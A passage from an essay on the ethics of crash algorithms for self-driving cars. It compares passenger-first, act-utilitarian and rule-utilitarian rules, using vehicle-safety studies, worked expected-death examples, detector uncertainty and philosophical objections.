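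That ratio is less certain than its frequent repetition suggests. In an earlier working paper with the same main title, White (2002) used a national sample of police-reported crashes from 1995 to 1999 to estimate what would happen if cars replaced larger vehicles. Replacing pickups and vans would prevent 3,695 fatal crashes a year for other people and cause 1,435 more for their former occupants, a ratio of 2.6 to 1. For SUVs, the figures were 796 and 1,819, so SUVs prevented more fatal crashes than they caused. But the sample contained only 16 fatal crashes for SUV occupants, too few to rely on. White's evidence supports the claim that pickups and vans caused more fatal crashes than they prevented, but not any exact ratio.

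Weight gives a cleaner comparison than vehicle type. Anderson and Auffhammer (2013), in *Pounds That Kill*, found that the risk of death in a vehicle rises by 40 to 50 per cent when the vehicle that hits it weighs an extra 1,000 pounds (about 450 kg), after allowing for the weight of the vehicle that is hit. They tested this in three ways. Picker, in *Vehicle Weight and Automotive Fatalities*, describes an earlier version of the study, based on 4.8 million collisions reported to police in eight states. About one collision in 500 was fatal, and the extra 1,000 pounds added roughly one death per thousand collisions.

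Extra weight doesn't always make a vehicle much safer for its own driver. Researchers at the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) estimated the effect of adding 500 pounds (about 230 kg) to vehicles lighter and heavier than the 4,000-pound average. The table combines results from Carrier Management (2025) and IIHS's *Supersizing vehicles offers minimal safety benefits — but substantial dangers*, in driver deaths per million registered vehicles a year.

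| Vehicle gaining 500 lb | Its own drivers | Drivers of the cars it crashes with |
|---|---|---|
| Car below average weight | 17 fewer deaths | 1 more |
| Car above average weight | 2 more | 2 more |
| SUV above average weight | less than 1 more | 2 more |
| Pickup above average weight | about 1 fewer, or less | 7 more |

Extra weight in a light car protects the driver a great deal and does little harm to others, but in a heavy pickup nearly all its effect is to harm others. SSTI's *The scramble for larger vehicles is putting more Americans' lives in danger* (2024) reports a more extreme estimate from *The Economist*, that the heaviest 1 per cent of SUVs and trucks cause more than a dozen deaths in other vehicles for every life they save.

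Pedestrians, unlike drivers, can't respond to the threat from SUVs by buying one. In *The Effect of Front-end Vehicle Height on Pedestrian Death Risk*, Tyndall (2024) studied 3,375 American crashes from 2016 to 2021, each involving one vehicle and one pedestrian. In total, 308 of the pedestrians died. He matched the vehicles to Canadian records of their dimensions and used the height of the bottom of the driver's window to approximate bonnet height. He allowed for speed, speed limit, light, weather, and the age and sex of the people involved.

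Each extra 10 cm of height at the front of the vehicle raised the odds of the pedestrian dying by 22 per cent. For children the increase was 81 per cent, though that figure comes from only 411 crashes. When Tyndall put weight, height and body type into one calculation, only height remained statistically significant. A taller front strikes an adult's chest or head instead of the legs, and is more likely to push the person under the vehicle than onto the bonnet.

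Tyndall estimates that limiting the height of vehicle fronts to 1.25 metres would save 509 pedestrians a year in the United States. The estimate falls to 293 if people drive the lower vehicles slightly faster, as drivers of smaller vehicles did in the crash records. He had to drop about three-quarters of the crashes because information was missing, and fatal crashes were over-represented in the rest. The speeds were police officers' estimates. He also found no clear effect of vehicle size on serious injuries among pedestrians who survived.

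Newer studies have found similar results. Robinson, Edwards and colleagues (2025), in *Do sports utility vehicles (SUVs) and light truck vehicles (LTVs) cause more*, combined 24 studies and found that the odds of a crash killing the pedestrian or cyclist were 44 per cent higher with an SUV or light truck than with an ordinary car, and 82 per cent higher for children. Most of the comparisons were American and did not adjust for differences such as speed, but they also cite a Belgian study in which 10 cm of extra front height raised the odds of death by 27 per cent, close to Tyndall's figure. Flint (2025), in *Effect of vehicle size on pedestrian and cyclist fatalities*, summarises a British study that also found more severe injuries from SUVs, especially among children.

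*Bigger isn't always better* (Vasquez, 2026) reports a *New York Times* estimate that 200 to 400 American pedestrians a year would have survived if cars had stayed about the size they were 25 years ago. Electric cars, which carry heavy batteries, may have a similar effect. *Electric vehicles reduce driver injury severity* (Lin, Tang and van Ommeren, 2026) concludes that electric cars protect their drivers better but increase the risk for other road users.

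This harm can be reduced, however. IIHS researchers report in *Crash incompatibility between cars, SUVs, and pickups in 2017-2022* that SUVs over 5,000 pounds were once linked to 1.9 times as many deaths in the cars they crashed with as ordinary cars were. The figure has since fallen to 1.2 times, which they attribute partly to better vehicle design.

### How far this carries over to software

Like a heavy vehicle, a passenger-first rule protects the person who chooses it and puts more risk on people who had no say. The IIHS figures also show that a small safety gain for people who are already well protected can do great harm to others. A car that gave its passengers strict priority would accept that exchange every time. In the three-option example, strict priority adds 52.5 expected deaths outside the car for each one it prevents inside.

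The ratios do not carry over to driving software. A vehicle's extra mass affects every collision, whereas the extra weight a rule gives to passengers matters only when the available paths divide the risk differently. Most of the vehicle studies also start from crashes that have already happened, but software can prevent a crash, and a car that brakes early to protect its passengers often protects the pedestrian too. The simulations by Tolksdorf and colleagues are a closer guide because they changed only the risk score in one planner.

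The sales figures don't prove demand for passenger-first software either. Tyndall reports that light trucks made up 78 per cent of new passenger vehicles in 2021, but people also buy them for space, towing and looks.

The risks that software and vehicle size pose to pedestrians can add up. Suppose that in option A the car has an 80 per cent chance of hitting each pedestrian, and a quarter of such impacts are fatal. If the front of the car were 10 cm taller, the fatal share would rise to about 29 per cent by Tyndall's estimate, and the expected deaths outside the car would rise from 0.60 to 0.69. A car that gives its passengers strict priority would still brake in lane.

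White's explanation of why the law failed to discourage heavy vehicles may also apply to software. American courts generally hold drivers to the same standard of care whatever they drive, so a careful driver of a heavy pickup pays nothing for the extra harm its weight causes. If courts asked only whether a self-driving car had driven carefully, its maker could program the car to give its passengers' safety a high weight without paying for the risk this shifted onto others.

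A passenger weight would also be harder to detect than a tall bonnet. Tyndall could measure the effect of height because the Canadian government publishes vehicle dimensions, and he still needed six years of national crash records. Researchers would have no published passenger weight to match to the crashes, so they would have to infer it from how the cars drive or persuade the maker to disclose it.

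## Writing a rule that minimises expected deaths in each case

With a passenger weight of 1, the cost function favours nobody, and the car follows the act-utilitarian rule. Leaving out delay and comfort for the moment, the formula is:

cost of a path = the sum, over everyone affected, of (probability of harm to that person × severity of the harm)

If only deaths count, the cost is the path's expected deaths.

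### From the formula to a planner

The planner repeats five steps many times a second:

1. List the paths the car could physically follow.
2. For each path, estimate each person's probability of harm and how severe the harm would be.
3. Multiply the two figures for each person and add up the results.
4. Take the path with the lowest total.
5. Drive the first fraction of a second of that path, then start again with new sensor readings.

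The planner by Geisslinger and colleagues follows these steps, though it combines the utilitarian sum with other principles. It also divides the sum by the number of road users the car has detected. This reduces the weight of risk once the planner adds a penalty for delay, though it can't change which path has the lowest risk, because the number is the same for every path. Suppose a cyclist is the only person in danger. If the car detects 60 people nearby instead of 6, her risk counts a tenth as much against lost time, and the car will pass closer to her to save a second. A programmer who wants to minimise total harm should leave out the division.

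A utilitarian can include delay in the sum by treating lost time as a very small harm. If a victim loses 40 years of life, or about 1.3 billion seconds, saving two passengers one second each justifies a risk of death of about 1 in 630 million.

Counting everyone equally doesn't always make a car drive cautiously. The "collective" score that Tolksdorf and colleagues tested comes close to the act-utilitarian rule. In one simulated merge, a car using this score accelerated into a narrow gap when the researchers assumed other drivers could predict its movements well. When the researchers assumed the drivers could not, the car slowed down and took a larger gap further back.

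Harm to passengers and harm to pedestrians are also hard to compare because they come from different measurements. *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* (2022) describes a simulated steering controller that estimates passenger injury from how far the car's body crumples and pedestrian injury from the speed at which the car hits the pedestrian. It then converts both into a single score. On its utilitarian setting, the controller chose the path with the least severe injury in every scenario. This confirms that the software follows its instructions, but not that the conversion is right. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) describes software that was trained to follow the rule instead of being given a written formula.

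### Onto the pavement

In the three-option example, the act-utilitarian car steers onto the pavement (C) because that option has the fewest expected deaths, at 0.19, compared with 0.23 for the wall (B) and 0.602 for braking in lane (A). Compared with braking, steering onto the pavement reduces expected deaths among the pedestrians by 0.57, but adds 0.008 among the passengers and 0.15 for the bystander. The bystander would have been in no danger if the car had braked, and now bears about 95 per cent of the added risk.

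The car would still choose C if only one pedestrian were in the road. Total expected deaths would then be 0.202 for A, 0.21 for B and 0.17 for C, so the car would put a 15 per cent risk on somebody standing on the pavement, mainly to spare the pedestrian in the road a 20 per cent risk.

The rule can also require a car to sacrifice its passengers. In *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, Patrick Lin (2016) imagines a car with one person in it on a narrow cliff road. A school bus with 28 children and a driver comes round the corner, partly in the car's lane. The car can brake and hit the bus, which endangers all 30 people, or drive off the cliff and kill its passenger. Both options give one expected death if each person in the collision has a one-in-30 chance of dying. Lin supposes the chance is one in three, which gives ten expected deaths, so the rule requires the car to drive off the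 cliff.

Near the threshold, a small error in the estimate determines whether the passenger lives. If the planner puts each person's risk at 3 per cent, the collision would cause an expected 0.9 deaths, and the car brakes. At 4 per cent it would cause an expected 1.2, and the car goes over the edge.

### When the car is wrong about what it sees

The pedestrians in the three-option example may turn out to be a reflection. Let p be the chance that they are real. The passengers and the bystander are in danger either way, so the expected deaths are:

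braking in lane: 0.002 + 0.6p

steering onto the pavement: 0.16 + 0.03p

The two are equal when p = 0.158 ÷ 0.57, or about 0.28, so steering onto the pavement does less harm only if the chance that the pedestrians are real is above 28 per cent. Steering into the wall causes 0.20 + 0.03p expected deaths, which is always worse than the pavement. The threshold is the same as for a swerve that might fail to help, because in both cases swerving adds 0.158 expected deaths for a chance of preventing 0.57.

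The car can only compare its own confidence with the threshold, and its confidence may be wrong in either direction:

| Car's confidence | True chance | What the car does | Expected deaths | Expected deaths with the better choice | Extra deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | Steers onto the pavement | 0.163 | 0.062 | 0.101 |
| 10% | 90% | Brakes in lane | 0.542 | 0.187 | 0.355 |

In the first row, ten such alarms cause about one death. The second error causes three and a half times as many deaths per occurrence, so which error causes more deaths overall depends on how often each happens.

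Both errors are realistic. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the confidence scores of modern 3D object detectors remain unreliable, especially in conditions unlike their training data. The usual corrections improve the scores in familiar conditions but don't adapt to new ones. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) concludes from two earlier studies that detectors in unfamiliar conditions fail mainly by missing objects, and that correcting their confidence may not stop their accuracy from falling. If the detector misses someone, the planner has no confidence score to correct.

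A maker can at least check the alarms it does get by recording all detections that the software marked "90 per cent", sorting them by weather and light, and counting how many were real. If fewer than 28 per cent of those in fog were real, the car should not swerve onto the pavement in fog because of such an alarm.

False alarms usually do far less harm if the car only brakes. In the example, steering onto the pavement to avoid someone who isn't there causes 80 times as many expected deaths as braking would. Driver-assistance systems provide some evidence from real roads. The OECD's *US Regulators Close Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation After AI Software Updates* (2026) reports that an American investigation into unexpected braking covered nearly 695,000 Teslas and ended with no reported crashes or injuries. The record is worse for heavier vehicles, with 347 incidents of false braking in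 Daimler lorries, including 24 crashes or fires, listed in a notice from the US road safety regulator, NHTSA.

Some utilitarians would say that a car that swerves for a reflection has made a mistake but not done wrong. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, judge an action by whether the agent could rationally believe that it would do the most good. For a self-driving car, they treat the software's designer as the agent. This excuses a designer whose well-tested detector fails once, but not one whose own records show that most "90 per cent" alarms in fog are false.

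### The helmet problem

Even with perfect estimates, the act-utilitarian rule can penalise people for being careful. In the case of the two motorcyclists, if a collision would kill the helmeted rider 40 per cent of the time and the rider without a helmet 60 per cent of the time (invented figures), the rule would have the car hit the helmeted rider.

If the car chose at random, the rider with the helmet would face a 20 per cent risk of death and the other rider 30 per cent. Under the act-utilitarian rule, the car always hits the rider with the helmet, so his risk is 40 per cent and the other rider's is zero. If he took off his helmet, both riders would be equally likely to die if hit, so the car would choose at random and his risk would fall to 30 per cent, although he would lose the helmet's protection in every other kind of crash.

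Goodall notes that a utilitarian car forced to hit one of two vehicles would also choose the one with the better safety rating. A car that protects its own passengers, Lin points out, would instead aim for the lighter vehicle. Lin compares both to military targeting because the software systematically selects a type of victim. He also expects brands known for safety to lose sales if buyers learn that their cars have become preferred targets.

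A utilitarian can reply that incentives are consequences too, so the planner should count them. In the example, hitting the rider with the helmet saves 0.2 expected deaths. If riding without a helmet for a year adds 1 in 5,000 to a rider's risk of death, that choice does more harm than good once it persuades more than 1,000 riders to go without one for a year. One crash would hardly persuade that many, but a policy that every car follows and every rider knows about might. Counting incentives therefore gives the utilitarian a reason to choose a general rule instead of judging each case separately.

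Taking incentives into account doesn't answer the complaint about fairness, because riders with helmets would be hit every time even if nobody changed their habits. Choosing at random would share the risk, but it would lead to 0.1 more expected deaths per crash than always hitting the rider with the helmet. Respondents to a web poll, Open Roboethics' *Results*, preferred a random choice to an informed one in this dilemma. Lin is also uneasy about choosing at random, because it leaves lives to luck when there may be reasons to decide one way.

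### Does the car use the bystander?

Many people object that in option C the car uses the bystander as a means of saving others. Kantian ethics forbids using people this way, whatever the result. Lawlor recalls Judith Jarvis Thomson's well-known case in which someone pushes a large man off a bridge so that his body stops a runaway trolley, a plan that would fail without him.

The pedestrians would be just as safe if the bystander were not on the pavement, so the car does not, strictly speaking, use him to save them, and the objection has to be that it harms him.

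The act-utilitarian rule does use people in other cases. In one of Lawlor's, a car has left its lane and is heading for two pedestrians on the pavement. A self-driving car could block it by accelerating into its path, but this would endanger the self-driving car's passenger. The rule would require this whenever it lowered expected deaths. Fiona Woollard, in *The New Trolley Problem*, points out that the passenger would not be sacrificing herself, because she does nothing while the car is used as a barrier with her inside it.

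### Doing harm and allowing it

The distinction between doing harm and allowing it fits the bystander better. In *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, Hübner and White (2018) start from the distinction between negative rights not to be harmed by others and positive rights to be helped by them. When the stakes are similar, negative rights generally take priority over positive ones, however many people are on each side. This would explain Foot's surgeon case.

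If the car brakes in its lane, nothing happens to the bystander. Hübner and White call such a person "uninvolved". Steering onto the pavement to help the pedestrians would violate his negative right, so the car may not do it, even if that would reduce the total number of deaths. Germany's ethics commission took a similar position when it rejected offsetting victims against one another.

But a car that hits the pedestrians also harms them, rather than just failing to help them. Hübner and White acknowledge that this may put the car in the position of Foot's trolley driver, who should kill as few people as possible. Teaching notes from the University of Colorado make the same point about self-driving cars, which will arguably do harm whichever way they go.

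Programming a car to brake is also a choice. Woollard argues that programming a car to act takes no more agency than programming it not to act. She imagines a self-driving car rushing a patient to hospital down a narrow road where a pedestrian is trapped. The patient will die if the car stops, but the car will crush the pedestrian if it carries on. Woollard thinks the car must stop, and that the simplest explanation is that carrying on counts as doing harm. By the same reasoning, a car that brakes in its lane and hits three people has done harm to them.

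Woollard does not conclude that the distinction is useless. People treat an ordinary car as an extension of its driver, so a driver who freezes and fails to swerve still does harm. Nobody has settled whose extension a self-driving car is, if anyone's, and she thinks society may have to decide.

She also thinks that it matters whether anyone is in the car. People may usually refuse to risk their own bodies for others, but an empty car has no passenger whose body is at risk. She thinks it is not too demanding to require empty cars to minimise deaths, provided that people agree that intervening is permissible and the law protects those responsible. In the three-option example, the expected deaths for an empty car are 0.60 if it brakes, 0.18 if it steers onto the pavement and 0.03 if it steers into the wall. The act-utilitarian rule would send it into the wall, and hardly anyone would object.

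### Who counts as involved

Hübner and White's second argument for protecting the bystander uses Thomson's idea that people can have stronger or weaker claims not to be harmed. It does not depend on the difference between doing and allowing. Someone on a pavement or in a café can reasonably expect to be safe there, did not choose to enter traffic, and may gain nothing from self-driving cars. People on the road have weaker claims because they accepted some risk.

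The two versions differ on who counts as involved. Under the first version, a driver in the next lane is uninvolved because he would be unhurt if the car kept to its course, but under the second he is involved because he chose to drive. In both versions, the car still minimises harm among the people involved.

In the three-option example, both versions rule out the pavement, but they may give different answers about the wall. If everyone in traffic counts as involved, passengers and pedestrians alike, the car hits the wall, because that gives 0.23 expected deaths and braking gives 0.602. If "uninvolved" means someone who would be unhurt if the car didn't swerve, the passengers almost qualify, since braking gives each of them only a 0.1 per cent risk. They could then claim the same protection as the bystander, and the car would brake. Hübner and White don't say which version programmers should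 adopt.

Kim and colleagues also limit the utilitarian sum by requiring the car to respect other people's autonomy. In their example, a pedestrian dashes in front of a car that is being followed closely by another. Braking hard might cause a rear-end collision, but their test allows it because everyone may still escape injury. The test forbids failing to brake, which is certain to kill or seriously injure the pedestrian. Taken literally, it would also allow the car to steer onto the pavement, since the bystander may escape unhurt. The test rules out certain harm but allows a 15 per cent risk of death.

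### Lawlor's case against swerving

Lawlor proposes a simpler constraint, that the car should not swerve if doing so puts anyone else at risk. In one of his cases, seven people are waiting to cross a road. The first judges the gap correctly and reaches the far lane. Five follow too late and are in the path of a self-driving car, and the last stays on the pavement. The car can brake and hit the five, swerve one way and hit the first, or swerve the other way and hit the one who stayed behind.

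A rule that counted only deaths would treat the two swerves alike. Lawlor expects most people to find the swerve onto the pavement clearly worse, and his explanation is that a pavement is a safe space. He extends the idea to anyone who is where they are allowed to be, including the person who crossed in time. If cars swerved to save the larger number, the five who misjudged the gap would in effect get her killed.

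He avoids basing the rule on blame because a car cannot reliably tell whether someone stepped into the road or was blown there by a gust of wind. Some of the people in danger are also blameless, such as a motorcycle passenger whose rider jumps a red light. The car should still not swerve into a cyclist to save that passenger.

Lawlor also counts the inside of the car as a safe space, so in the three-option example his car would brake in its lane. A passenger-first car would do the same, but because braking is safest for its passengers. If the pavement were safest for them, it would drive there, and Lawlor's car would not.

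When swerving carries little risk, Lawlor's rule can lead to many more expected deaths than swerving would. He adds probabilities to Nyholm and Smids's case of the lorry and the five passengers. If the car stays in its lane, there is a 90 per cent chance of a collision, in which each passenger would have a 40 per cent chance of dying. That comes to 1.8 expected deaths. If it swerves, a pedestrian on the pavement has a 1 per cent chance of dying. Lawlor says that the car still should not swerve, just as a surgeon may not subject one patient to a 1 per cent risk of death, without consent, to save five others. He would permit only a negligible risk, which he puts far below 1 per cent.

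This is less convincing than Lawlor's case against a 15 per cent risk. Surgeons ask for consent, but every driver who passes a pavement exposes the people on it to some danger without asking. The comparison with surgery is also too weak to justify accepting 1.8 expected deaths to avoid 0.01. A programmer would still need a figure for "negligible", and Lawlor doesn't give one.

### A policy that lowers everyone's risk

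Utilitarians can reply to all these objections that programmers set a policy before anyone knows who will be in which position in an accident. Hübner and White describe a version of this argument by Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller. In it, people cannot know their position in a future accident, so they should assume an equal chance of each. Anyone who wants to survive will then choose the rule that minimises total harm.

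The three-option example has six positions: two passengers, three pedestrians and one bystander. Someone with an equal chance of being any of them has a 10 per cent risk of death if the car brakes, 3.8 per cent if it hits the wall and 3.2 per cent if it steers onto the pavement, so even a selfish person would choose the pavement.

Hübner and White answer with John Harris's "survival lottery". Everyone in an imaginary society has a number. Whenever one person's organs could save two or more patients, a computer draws a number, and doctors kill the person who holds it and give the organs to the patients. The scheme raises everyone's chance of living longer, but most people find it monstrous. The parallel is imperfect, because the patients are dying of disease, whereas the pedestrians are in danger from the car itself. The lottery still shows that lowering everyone's risk is not enough to make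 a policy acceptable.

Lawlor questions whether the policy would lower everyone's risk. Careful people rarely step out from behind vans, so swerving is less likely to save them than other people, but they are as likely as anyone to be on the pavement. A rule against swerving gives them more control over their own safety, and Lawlor suggests that it might even make the roads safer by rewarding caution.

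In the example, suppose that a person who is not one of the pedestrians is twice as likely to be a passenger as to be the bystander. Someone who is never one of the pedestrians then has a 0.07 per cent risk of death if the car brakes and a 5.3 per cent risk if it swerves onto the pavement. Swerving is safer for people who would be one of the pedestrians in more than about 22 per cent of such emergencies, and braking is safer for people more careful than that.

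## Writing a general rule chosen for its overall results

A rule-utilitarian programmer compares general rules before any car is on the road. She then programs the cars with the rule that would do the least harm overall. The cars follow that rule even in an emergency where another action would do less harm.

### The theory behind the rule

In 1712 the philosopher George Berkeley wrote that people should frame moral rules for the good of mankind, but then follow the rules themselves when they act. Philosophers first worked this idea out clearly in the 1950s. Richard Brandt, one of the first to do so, held that a person's act is right if the best moral code for their society would permit it.

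Brad Hooker, a later defender, gives a fuller version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003). In his version, an act is wrong if it breaks the code of rules that would have the greatest expected value once the overwhelming majority of each new generation accepted it. Rule consequentialism includes rule utilitarianism, but some forms of it count goods such as fairness as well as welfare.

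Hooker judges a rule by all the effects of people accepting it, not only the effects of their obeying it, because a rule can reassure people just by being in force. He suggests assuming that about 90 per cent of people accept the rule, because a code designed for perfect obedience would not cover how to deal with people who disobey. A rule for self-driving cars likewise has to work on roads where human drivers still speed and pedestrians step out without looking.

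He also subtracts the burden of teaching the rule. Suppose a simple code would produce n units of good once people accepted it, and a complicated one n + 5. If the burdens of teaching them are 1 and 7, the simple code is better, with a net value of n − 1 rather than n − 2. This argument for simplicity is weaker for cars, because copying a complicated rule to a million of them takes almost no effort. But pedestrians and human drivers still have to learn what the cars will do, so the part of the rule they rely on has to be simple.

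R. M. Hare's *Moral Conflicts* (1978) divides moral thinking into two levels. At the intuitive level, people apply fairly simple principles learned in advance. Without such principles, he says, they would be like someone who has forgotten how to drive and must work out from scratch, at every moment, what to do with the steering wheel and brake. At the critical level, people consider a situation in full detail and from the position of everyone in it. Hare argues that thinking this way leads to the same judgements as act utilitarianism, but that people should not attempt it under stress, because they lack the time and easily "cook" the result in their own favour, for example by persuading themselves that a convenient lie hurts nobody.

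Hooker and Hare would both tell a programmer to do the utilitarian thinking in advance and have the car follow the resulting rule on the road. They would disagree about a car that followed a good rule and killed three people when breaking it would have killed one. On Hooker's theory the car's action was right, but on the act-utilitarian view of rightness that Hare starts from, it was wrong even though the car followed the right procedure.

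Hare's reasons only partly apply to software. A computer can compare hundreds of paths in the time a driver takes to flinch, and it has no life of its own to protect. But calculating quickly doesn't improve bad sensor data, and a carmaker can manipulate the numbers to favor its customers months before a crash.

### Three candidate rules

The theory gives a procedure with four steps:

1. List the candidate rules.
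2. For each one, estimate the total harm if all cars follow it and everyone knows it, including any harm that results from people changing their behaviour.
3. Adopt the rule with the lowest total.
4. Program the cars to follow it without recalculating total harm in an emergency.

The car still has to estimate whatever the rule depends on, such as whether the next lane is empty, but it doesn't add up the expected deaths for each option and choose the option with the fewest.

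Three rules are worth comparing. "Always brake" keeps the car in its lane whatever happens. The "empty-space rule" has the car obey traffic law and leave its lane in an emergency only if the space it moves into is empty. The "uninvolved-person rule" forbids the car from steering at anyone who isn't already part of the emergency.

In the three-option example, always braking gives option A. The empty-space rule gives the same result, because there is a bystander on the pavement and a wall on the other side. The uninvolved-person rule forbids the pavement (C) but allows both braking (A) and hitting the wall (B), so it needs a second instruction to choose between them. If the car must then minimise expected deaths among the people already involved, it hits the wall, and each passenger faces a 10 per cent risk. A programmer who thinks that is too much risk for passengers has to add a limit on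 it.

If the pavement were empty, option C would cause only 0.04 expected deaths. The other two rules would then allow option C, while a car that always brakes would still cause 0.602 expected deaths.

### A thousand alarms

Suppose a fleet of cars meets the three-option emergency 1,000 times. In 200 cases the pedestrians are real, and in the other 800 the software has mistaken a reflection for people. A bystander is on the pavement every time. The table gives the expected deaths.

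| What the cars do | Pedestrians | Passengers | Bystanders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always brake in lane | 120 | 2 | 0 | 122 |
| Always steer onto the pavement | 6 | 10 | 150 | 166 |
| Steer onto the pavement if the pedestrians are real, otherwise brake | 6 | 3.6 | 30 | 39.6 |
| Steer into the wall if the pedestrians are real, otherwise brake | 6 | 41.6 | 0 | 47.6 |

The last two rows assume that the car always knows whether the pedestrians are real. If it does, choosing case by case between swerving onto the pavement and braking saves 82 more lives than always braking. Choosing between swerving into the wall and braking saves almost as many and kills no bystanders, but most of those who die are passengers.

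Real cars make mistakes. If the car misreads a share e of the alarms in each direction, taking real pedestrians for reflections and reflections for pedestrians equally often, the total for choosing between the pavement and braking is:

expected deaths = 39.6 + 208.8e

That comes to 60 deaths if the car misreads 10 per cent of alarms, 81 at 20 per cent and 102 at 30 per cent. At 39 per cent the total reaches 122, and the car does no better than if it always braked. For the choice between the wall and braking, the break-even error rate is 32 per cent.

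If there is no bystander in half of the 1,000 alarms, and the cars follow the empty-space rule by steering onto the pavement whenever it is clear, whether or not the pedestrians are real, expected deaths fall from 122 to 69. The rule works well here because a needless swerve onto an empty pavement causes only 0.01 expected deaths, against 0.002 for braking, so swerving is worthwhile if there is even a 1.4 per cent chance that the pedestrians are real. With a bystander present, that threshold is 28 per cent.

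The car could also overlook someone on the pavement. But if each person it overlooked faced the bystander's 15 per cent risk, it would have to overlook someone in about 350 of the 500 swerves to lose the whole benefit. These figures are invented, and a steep kerb or a row of lamp posts would make swerving more dangerous. Still, the empty-space rule would do better than always braking even if the figures were wrong by a large amount.

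### The collapse objection

The fleet figures illustrate the best-known objection to rule utilitarianism. Whenever a rule does more harm than some alternative, a rule-utilitarian seems bound to add an exception. "Always brake" becomes "brake unless the pavement is empty", then "brake unless the pavement is empty or the pedestrians are probably real", and so on. Once she has added every useful exception, the rule prescribes exactly what an act-utilitarian calculation would, so the rule is unnecessary.

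A critic can also argue that a well-designed act-utilitarian car would account for its own error rate. When the car misreads 39 per cent of alarms, only 28 per cent of the alarms it classifies as real pedestrians are real, and when the share is lower than that, braking is safer than steering onto the pavement. The car would therefore stop swerving at the same error rate at which always braking becomes the better rule, so on these totals always braking beats case-by-case choice only if the car underestimates how often it is wrong.

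Hooker replies that rule utilitarians should compare the results of people accepting each rule, and that accepting a rule with endless exceptions has worse results. If everyone knows that others will make an exception whenever they think it does some good, nobody can rely on anybody. For cars, this reply depends on predictability, trust and ease of checking, which the fleet totals don't include.

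Other people can plan around a car only if they know what it will do. *Ethics of automated vehicles* (Reed, Leiman and colleagues, 2021) cites a finding by Goodall that self-driving cars were 4.8 times as likely to be struck from behind as cars with human drivers. Goodall thinks one likely reason is where and when the self-driving cars stop at junctions. This shows that surprising other drivers is dangerous, but not that simple rules prevent surprises. For example, a car that braked for every reflection would be following a simple rule and would still surprise the driver behind it.

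The argument from trust is that people will fear cars that might sacrifice them whenever that would save more people. Philosophers disagree about how far trust depends on rules. Hooker's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several who argue that trust would break down in a society where people always calculated the best result, and two, Peter Singer and David Lewis, who argue that it would not.

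It is easier to show that a rule can be checked. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (Collenette, Dennis and Fisher, 2022) reviews all 307 rules of the UK Highway Code and turns those that apply to self-driving cars into 313 short logical statements. The car sends a program its information about the road and its planned actions. The program returns a list of actions, each marked "must" if the law requires it or "should" if the Highway Code only recommends it. If visibility is seriously reduced, for example, the car must have its headlights on and should have its fog lights on. A regulator can then check whether the car followed the list, without seeing the maker's source code.

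This assumes that the car reports its beliefs truthfully. Collenette and colleagues mention that Volkswagen sold cars whose software behaved differently in emissions tests, but they set that problem aside. Even so, an inspector with a video recording can see whether a car steered into an empty lane, but not whether it was right to put a 70 per cent probability on the pedestrians being real.

How large these benefits must be to justify a rule depends on the rule and on the car's judgement. A car with perfect judgement saves 82 more lives per 1,000 alarms than a rule of always braking, and greater predictability would hardly make up for that. A car that misreads one alarm in five saves 41 more. If half the pavements are empty, the same car saves only about 20 more than the empty-space rule. The collapse objection is therefore strongest against crude rules and weakens as the rule improves and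 the car's judgement gets worse.

Critics also accuse rule utilitarians of "rule worship", meaning that they would follow a rule even when it led to catastrophe. Hooker answers by including a rule that requires people to prevent disaster even if they have to break other rules. It applies only when far more is at stake than usual, so it doesn't turn the theory back into case-by-case calculation. A programmer would have to specify how much more. If she set the threshold at preventing five expected deaths, the car would keep to its ordinary rule in the three-option example, but in Lin's cliff-road case it would drive over the edge, because that would lead to one expected death instead of ten.

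### Pedestrians who know that cars will stop

A rule may produce worse results than expected once people adapt to it. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) models an encounter between a pedestrian and a car at a crossing as a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Today the pedestrian usually yields, even with the right of way, because the driver might be drunk or looking at a phone and the pedestrian has far more to lose. A self-driving car is never drunk or distracted and always stops if it has room to. Pedestrians who know this can cross wherever they like, and cyclists can ride in the middle of the lane.

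In his imagined 2050, the centres of Manhattan and San Francisco are gridlocked and children play basketball in residential streets. Planners could respond by fencing off the pavements and fining jaywalkers, or by giving the streets to pedestrians.

This effect comes from a thought experiment and a model, and it may take a long time to appear. The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell* reports Millard-Ball's own caveat that pedestrians can exploit self-driving cars only if they can tell them apart from other cars. While both kinds share the road, a careful pedestrian will wait to see whether the car stops.

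Most of the harm he describes is delay, but people can die when somebody steps out too late for the car to stop. If a habit of stepping out raised the number of real emergencies in the fleet example from 200 to 300, another 60 people would die under a rule of always braking. But people would pick up that habit from cars that stop reliably, which all three candidate rules require. The habit is therefore a reason to approach crossings more slowly, and it doesn't favour always braking over the other rules.

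A change in behaviour affects the choice between rules only if one rule encourages it more than another. Suppose people stepped into the road more often because they knew cars would swerve to save them. If the cars classified every alarm correctly, the number of real emergencies would have to rise from 200 to about 630 before case-by-case swerving led to as many deaths as always braking. If the cars misclassified one alarm in five, a rise to about 350 would be enough.

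Millard-Ball remarks that a good way to win at chicken is to behave like a sociopath who would rather die than swerve. A rule-utilitarian has to consider a rule under which cars are sometimes programmed not to stop for people in the road, since it might teach people to stay on the pavement. But the threat would deter only people who thought about it, and the cars would also hit small children and anyone who tripped. Lower speeds would prevent more deaths without killing some people to deter others.

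### Bracanović's case for no settings at all

A rule that people know about can also frighten them. In *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, Bracanović argues, partly on utilitarian grounds, that cars should have no settings that let them choose one human life over another. He begins the utilitarian part with Gilbert Harman's variation on Foot's surgeon case, in which a healthy man in room 306, in hospital for routine tests, has organs that could save five people.

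Killing him would save a net four lives, yet most utilitarians reject it. Under Brandt's theory, the reason is that people would distrust doctors and avoid hospitals, so a rule allowing such killings might cause more deaths than it prevented. A follower of Hare could say that doctors are biased and fallible and would often choose the wrong person, so they should not make such calculations in their everyday work. Singer, discussing a different case, observes that if scientists kidnapped adults from public parks for lethal experiments, everyone who entered a park would suffer the further harm of being afraid.

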